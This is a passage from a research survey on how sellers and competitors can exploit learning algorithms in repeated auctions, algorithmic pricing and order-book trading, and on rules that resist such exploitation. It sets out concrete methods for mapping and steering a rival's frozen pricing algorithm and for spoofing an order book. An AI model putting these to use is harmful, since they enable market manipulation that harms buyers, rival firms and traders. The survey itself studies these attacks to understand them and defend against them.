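| 1/2 | 2,500 | −1/2 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 | Never |

At a value of 1/4, the buyer overpays for 1,667 rounds and then stops bidding. At 1/2, it overpays until the end of the game. Weighted by how often each value occurs, the seller's total is about 3,333 points, or 1/3 per round. If the buyer uses multiplicative weights with η = 0.01, the seller averages nearly the same amount, 0.330 per round.

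### Taking nearly all the value

The seller can do better by offering several options, which stand for different high bids. Each option is unavailable at first, then free for a while, and then costs 1 until the end. In the following version of Braverman and colleagues' schedule, each free period lasts a tenth of the remaining game, and a new option becomes free as soon as the previous one starts to cost 1. The table follows a buyer who values the item at 1/2.

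| Rounds | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Buyer chooses | Payment | Buyer's net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Free | – | – | Option 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 1,001–1,500 | Costs 1 | Free | – | Option 1 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,501–1,900 | Costs 1 | Free | – | Option 2 | 0 | 450 |
| 1,901–2,350 | Costs 1 | Costs 1 | Free | Option 2 | 450 | 225 |
| 2,351–2,710 | Costs 1 | Costs 1 | Free | Option 3 | 0 | 405 |

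When the seller starts charging for option 1, it leads option 2 by 500 points. Option 1 then loses half a point per round while option 2 gains half a point, so the buyer takes 500 rounds to switch and pays 1 in each. For a buyer with value v, the lead would be 1,000v points and the gap would still close by one point per round, so the buyer would pay for 1,000v rounds. A buyer with a higher value therefore pays for longer, although the seller never learns that value.

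The buyer's net gain shrinks by 10% from the end of one free period to the end of the next. With 22 options, little of it is left by the end of the game. A buyer with a value of 1 has no reason to leave option 1 and pays in 9,000 of the 10,000 rounds.

| Seller's plan | Average revenue per round |
|---|---|
| Best fixed price | 0.25 |
| Free for half the game, then 1 | 0.33 |
| 22 options | 0.45 |
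| Buyer's full value | 0.50 |

In a long enough game, the seller can get as close as it likes to the buyer's full value by shortening the free periods and adding options. Braverman and colleagues prove this for every mean-based buyer, and the same schedule works whatever the probability of each value. The seller therefore avoids the planning problem that Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show to be hard in general games.

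### How a buyer can protect itself

In the two-stage schedule, a buyer with a value of 1/2 ends up with nothing. If it had copied the decisions it made when its value was 1/4, it would have stopped after 1,667 overpriced rounds and kept 1,667 points.

Braverman and colleagues use this idea to design a safer learning rule. The buyer runs a separate copy of a no-regret rule for each possible value, and each copy can also bid as if the value were lower. Low regret against these extra options means that the buyer would have gained little by imitating itself at a lower value. Its purchases and payments over the whole game therefore satisfy nearly the same conditions as a one-off sale in which buyers have no reason to misstate their values. The seller can do no better in such a sale than set a fixed price, so its total revenue over the game exceeds the sum of the monopoly revenues for each round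 by at most a sublinear amount.

The rule resembles the conversion for swap regret, with values swapped instead of actions, and it also learns slowly. Kumar and colleagues put its regret at order T^(7/8) when values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, that is about 180,000 points over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a rule with regret of order √T.

A simpler precaution is never to bid above the item's value. This defeats both schedules above, because they rely on buyers with low values choosing high bids. The rule is easy to adopt in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, because overbidding never helps there.

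The seller can still beat a fixed price by gradually lowering its reserve price, the lowest bid it will accept. In the same example, suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins, but a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game.

- A buyer with a value of 1/4 bids 1/4 and pays in the last two thirds.
- A buyer with a value of 1/2 bids 1/2 in the first third and then switches to 1/4. (The seller charges slightly less than the bid, so that the early rounds are worth winning.)
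- A buyer with a value of 1 bids 1/2 throughout. The lower bid earns it more per round once that bid can win, but its total catches up only at the end.

The seller averages 7/24, or about 0.29. Braverman and colleagues' linear program shows that, in this example, this is the most the seller can get from a no-regret buyer who never overbids. With other distributions of values, the seller's revenue can be many times the monopoly revenue and still be a tiny fraction of the buyer's full value.

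### Several buyers

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the attack to any number of mean-based buyers whose values follow the same distribution. With two buyers like the one in the example, the seller can average 0.44 per round by always charging 1, since at least one buyer has a value of 1 in 44% of rounds. The new attack can bring the seller's average arbitrarily close to 0.66, the average of the higher of the two values.

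The seller now has to give the item to the buyer with the highest value in nearly every round, so buyers with different values must choose different options. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues divide the game into phases. In the first half of each phase, the seller runs a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Buyers do best by choosing the option that matches their value, so those options build up a higher total payoff than the others. In the second half, the seller adds a surcharge that takes back what the buyers gained.

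They call this auction "fairly impractical", and it relies on overbidding. When buyers never overbid, the simpler approach of lowering the reserve price over time is the seller's best plan against one buyer but not always against several. The safer rule of Braverman and colleagues also works for several buyers. If every buyer uses a version of it, the seller can do no better in the long run than repeat the best one-round auction.

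### Gradient ascent in first-price auctions

Display advertising has largely moved from second-price to first-price auctions, where bidders must work out how far below their value to bid. Most learning rules proposed for this are mean-based and therefore open to manipulation. Kumar and colleagues show that online gradient ascent, a standard rule that is not mean-based, resists such manipulation.

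Their version works with the probability of bidding at least a given amount. Suppose bids go up in steps of 0.1, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer currently bids 0.3 or more with probability 0.4, which means it does so when its value is above 0.6. After the auction, it learns that 0.3 was the lowest winning bid. At a value of 0.6, winning at 0.3 would have gained it 0.3. With a step size of 0.01, the rule raises the probability of bidding at least 0.3 by 0.003. Bidding higher would only have wasted money, so the rule lowers the probabilities of bidding at least 0.4, at least 0.5 and so on by 0.001 each. It then moves the results to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

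This last correction protects the buyer. Suppose the evidence for a bid would raise its probability by 0.01 per round for 1,000 rounds. A follow-the-regularized-leader rule with a Euclidean penalty keeps adding up the evidence, so its internal score reaches 10 while the probability stays at 1. If the evidence then reverses, the probability doesn't begin to fall for another 900 rounds. Gradient ascent corrects its position after every step, so no excess builds up. The probability starts to fall at once and reaches zero after 100 rounds.

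Kumar and colleagues prove that, over T rounds, the seller's total revenue exceeds the total monopoly revenue by at most √(2KT), where K is the number of possible bids above zero. With 100 such bids and a million rounds, the excess is at most 0.014 per round. The buyer's regret is at most twice √(2KT). A second version doesn't require the distribution of the buyer's values. With that version, an advertiser can gain at most order √T by lying to its own bidding agent. Kolumbus and Nisan found this kind of manipulation to be profitable in other markets.

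These guarantees cover only first-price auctions. They also assume that the buyer has independent values from round to round and sees the lowest winning bid after each auction, which many platforms reveal.

*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) shows how to turn simpler learning rules into bidding rules with the same kind of protection. When the buyer knows its distribution of values, regret over T rounds with K possible bids falls from order √(TK) to order √(T log K). With 100 possible bids and a million rounds, regret is about 2,100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

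Many advertisers also have budgets, and their software often controls spending with a PID controller, a feedback rule that adjusts bids when spending departs from its target. These adjustments are deterministic, so a rival bidder can predict them. Even so, *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) proves that the rule resists manipulation by a strategic rival if the two bidders' values are drawn from the same joint distribution in every round, independently of earlier rounds. A rival can exploit some more sophisticated learning rules for bidders with budgets because they adapt quickly whenever the rival changes its behaviour.

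### Mapping a rival's pricing algorithm

Sellers also use algorithms to set prices, often in response to competitors' prices. A competitor can exploit such an algorithm by learning how it reacts. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) simulate this with two firms that have no production costs and sell the same product at prices between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.04.

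The rival uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each possible next price, given the current prices. Rocher and colleagues take three such algorithms from earlier research, known here as TES, KLN and CAL. They train each one against a copy of itself and then freeze it, so that it always responds the same way to the same pair of prices.

The attack has two phases.

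1. The attacker varies its own price and records the rival's next price each time. This produces a map in which each point is a pair of prices and each arrow is a move that the attacker can bring about. When the attacker has tried everything at the current point, it takes the shortest route to a point where something is still untested.
2. The attacker finds the loop in this map with the highest average profit, using a standard algorithm. It steers the market to that loop and repeats it indefinitely.

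Mapping took at most 1,753 price changes against TES, 1,464 against KLN and 1,562 against CAL. The attacker began without knowing the rival's algorithm and ended up with the same profit as if it had known it from the start.

The table gives average profits per round, with the rival's first. The attacker either maximises its own profit or tries to raise both firms' profits equally.

| Market | Rival | Two copies of the rival's algorithm | Attack for own profit | Attack for joint profit |
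|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper firm gets every buyer | TES | 0.002, 0.003 | 0, 0.600 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Same, but fewer people buy at high prices | KLN | 0.091, 0.091 | 0, 0.243 | 0.091, 0.091 |
| Cheaper firm gets more buyers, but not all | CAL | 0.278, 0.233 | 0.229, 0.363 | 0.255, 0.255 |

In the first market, the attacker leads TES to charge 0.8 but charges 0.6 itself, so TES sells nothing. TES would keep this price forever because it has stopped learning. CAL's losses are much smaller because it keeps some buyers even when its price is higher.

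A firm that suddenly earns nothing will probably replace its algorithm. Rocher and colleagues simulated this by letting the rival retrain against the attacker and then having the attacker map it again. Over ten rounds of retraining, both firms' profits tended to fall. Against TES, the attacker did well for three rounds before both firms' profits fell to zero.

The attack for joint profit is meant to avoid this by giving the rival no reason to intervene. Rocher and colleagues call it "adversarial collusion" because one firm produces the high prices of a cartel without the other's agreement. But compared with a market where both firms use the rival's algorithm, it raises combined profits only when the rival uses TES. KLN and CAL already keep prices high when they play against copies of themselves.

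An attacker can also maximise its own profit while keeping the rival's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. The attacker then earns 0.600 against TES, 0.186 against KLN and 0.360 against CAL. TES earned almost nothing before the attack, so its owner would notice no change in profit.

The attack aimed at the attacker's own profit still works with two rivals instead of one, earning the attacker between 0.238 and 0.280. The attack aimed at joint profit does much worse in the TES market, where no firm earns more than 0.044. The number of price combinations to map also grows exponentially with the number of firms.

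Competition law may not cover a firm that raises prices in this way. Rocher and colleagues note that US officials have suggested algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. In the European Union, the arrangement might count as a concerted practice if the rival knew about the manipulation. Rocher and colleagues suggest that regulators consider restricting algorithms that explicitly maximise shared profits.

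### Spoofing traders who learn from the order book

On most stock exchanges, traders can see a list of other traders' unfilled orders, called the limit order book. Spoofing means placing orders in the book while intending to cancel them before they trade. Wang and Wellman studied its effect on learning traders in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017).

Their simulated market has two kinds of ordinary trader. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book and base their offers on their own estimate of what the asset is worth. Heuristic belief learners use recent orders and trades to estimate the chance that an offer at each price will succeed, and choose the price with the highest expected profit.

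A spoofer who wants to raise the price places large buy orders just below the best current bid, where they are visible but unlikely to trade. Suppose a learner considering a bid of 98 has records of six units sold or offered at 98 or less, which suggest the bid will succeed, and two units of unfilled bids at 98 or more, which suggest it will fail. The learner estimates a 75% chance of success. If the spoofer adds 12 units of unfilled bids at 98, the estimate falls to 30%, and the learner is likely to bid more.

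Wang and Wellman simulated many mixtures of the two strategies and looked for those in which no trader would gain by switching. Learning from the order book was generally worthwhile when there was no spoofing. Spoofing moved prices in the direction the spoofer wanted. After traders adjusted their choice of strategy, fewer used the order book and their combined gains from trade were generally lower. But most markets still had some learners, so spoofing continued to work.

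In 2018, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman proposed hiding from everyone the price levels closest to the current market price. This makes it harder for a spoofer to place orders that are both visible and influential, but honest learners also lose information, so the benefit depends on the market. Later work tested learners that ignore orders at the price levels where spoofing is most likely.

### How well the assumptions fit real markets

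The main field evidence on learning bidders comes from a 2015 study of Bing advertisers by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos. As Braverman and colleagues describe it, for most bidders there is some value per click at which their bids would have had low regret. The researchers could not observe these values, so they inferred them from the bids. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the bids of regular participants in frequent advertising auctions move in cycles, look as if algorithms produced them, and do not match the equilibrium of a single auction.

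This evidence supports the view that many bidders learn, but the attacks also depend on which algorithm the bidders use. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues point out that the Bing study makes no claim about this. Multiplicative weights and gradient ascent both have low regret, yet a seller can take nearly all the value from a bidder using multiplicative weights and, in a first-price auction, little more than the monopoly revenue from one using gradient ascent. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) notes that automated bidding agents increasingly use no-regret techniques, but this does not establish whether those techniques are mean-based.

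Low regret over a whole campaign also doesn't show whether bidders would change their rule after a run of losses. In the schedule with many options, a buyer with a value of 1/2 first pays twice what the item is worth for 500 rounds in a row. An advertiser who checked recent results would notice these losses, but one who checked only the campaign's total would not, because the total never falls below zero.

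A falling reserve price is the most plausible of the seller's attacks, because it works on buyers who never overbid and looks like an ordinary auction. Search engines don't usually publish how they set reserve prices. Braverman and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that these prices change over time even with only one bidder, though a seller might have many reasons to change them.

The strongest assumption in the pricing simulations is that the rival has stopped learning. The attacker also estimates the rival's profits by assuming that both firms have the same costs and face the same demand. The time needed to map an algorithm is less of an obstacle. Rocher and colleagues cite research showing that some Amazon sellers change their prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. At 500 changes a day, mapping an algorithm over 1,500 steps would take three days.

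Some real pricing rules are much simpler than the ones in the simulations. In 2011, two sellers' algorithms pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon to more than $23 million. One of them set its price at about 1.27 times the other's. A competitor could exploit such a rule after seeing only a few price changes, for instance by pricing just under the most that buyers would pay, so that the rule's owner would charge more than that and lose the sales.
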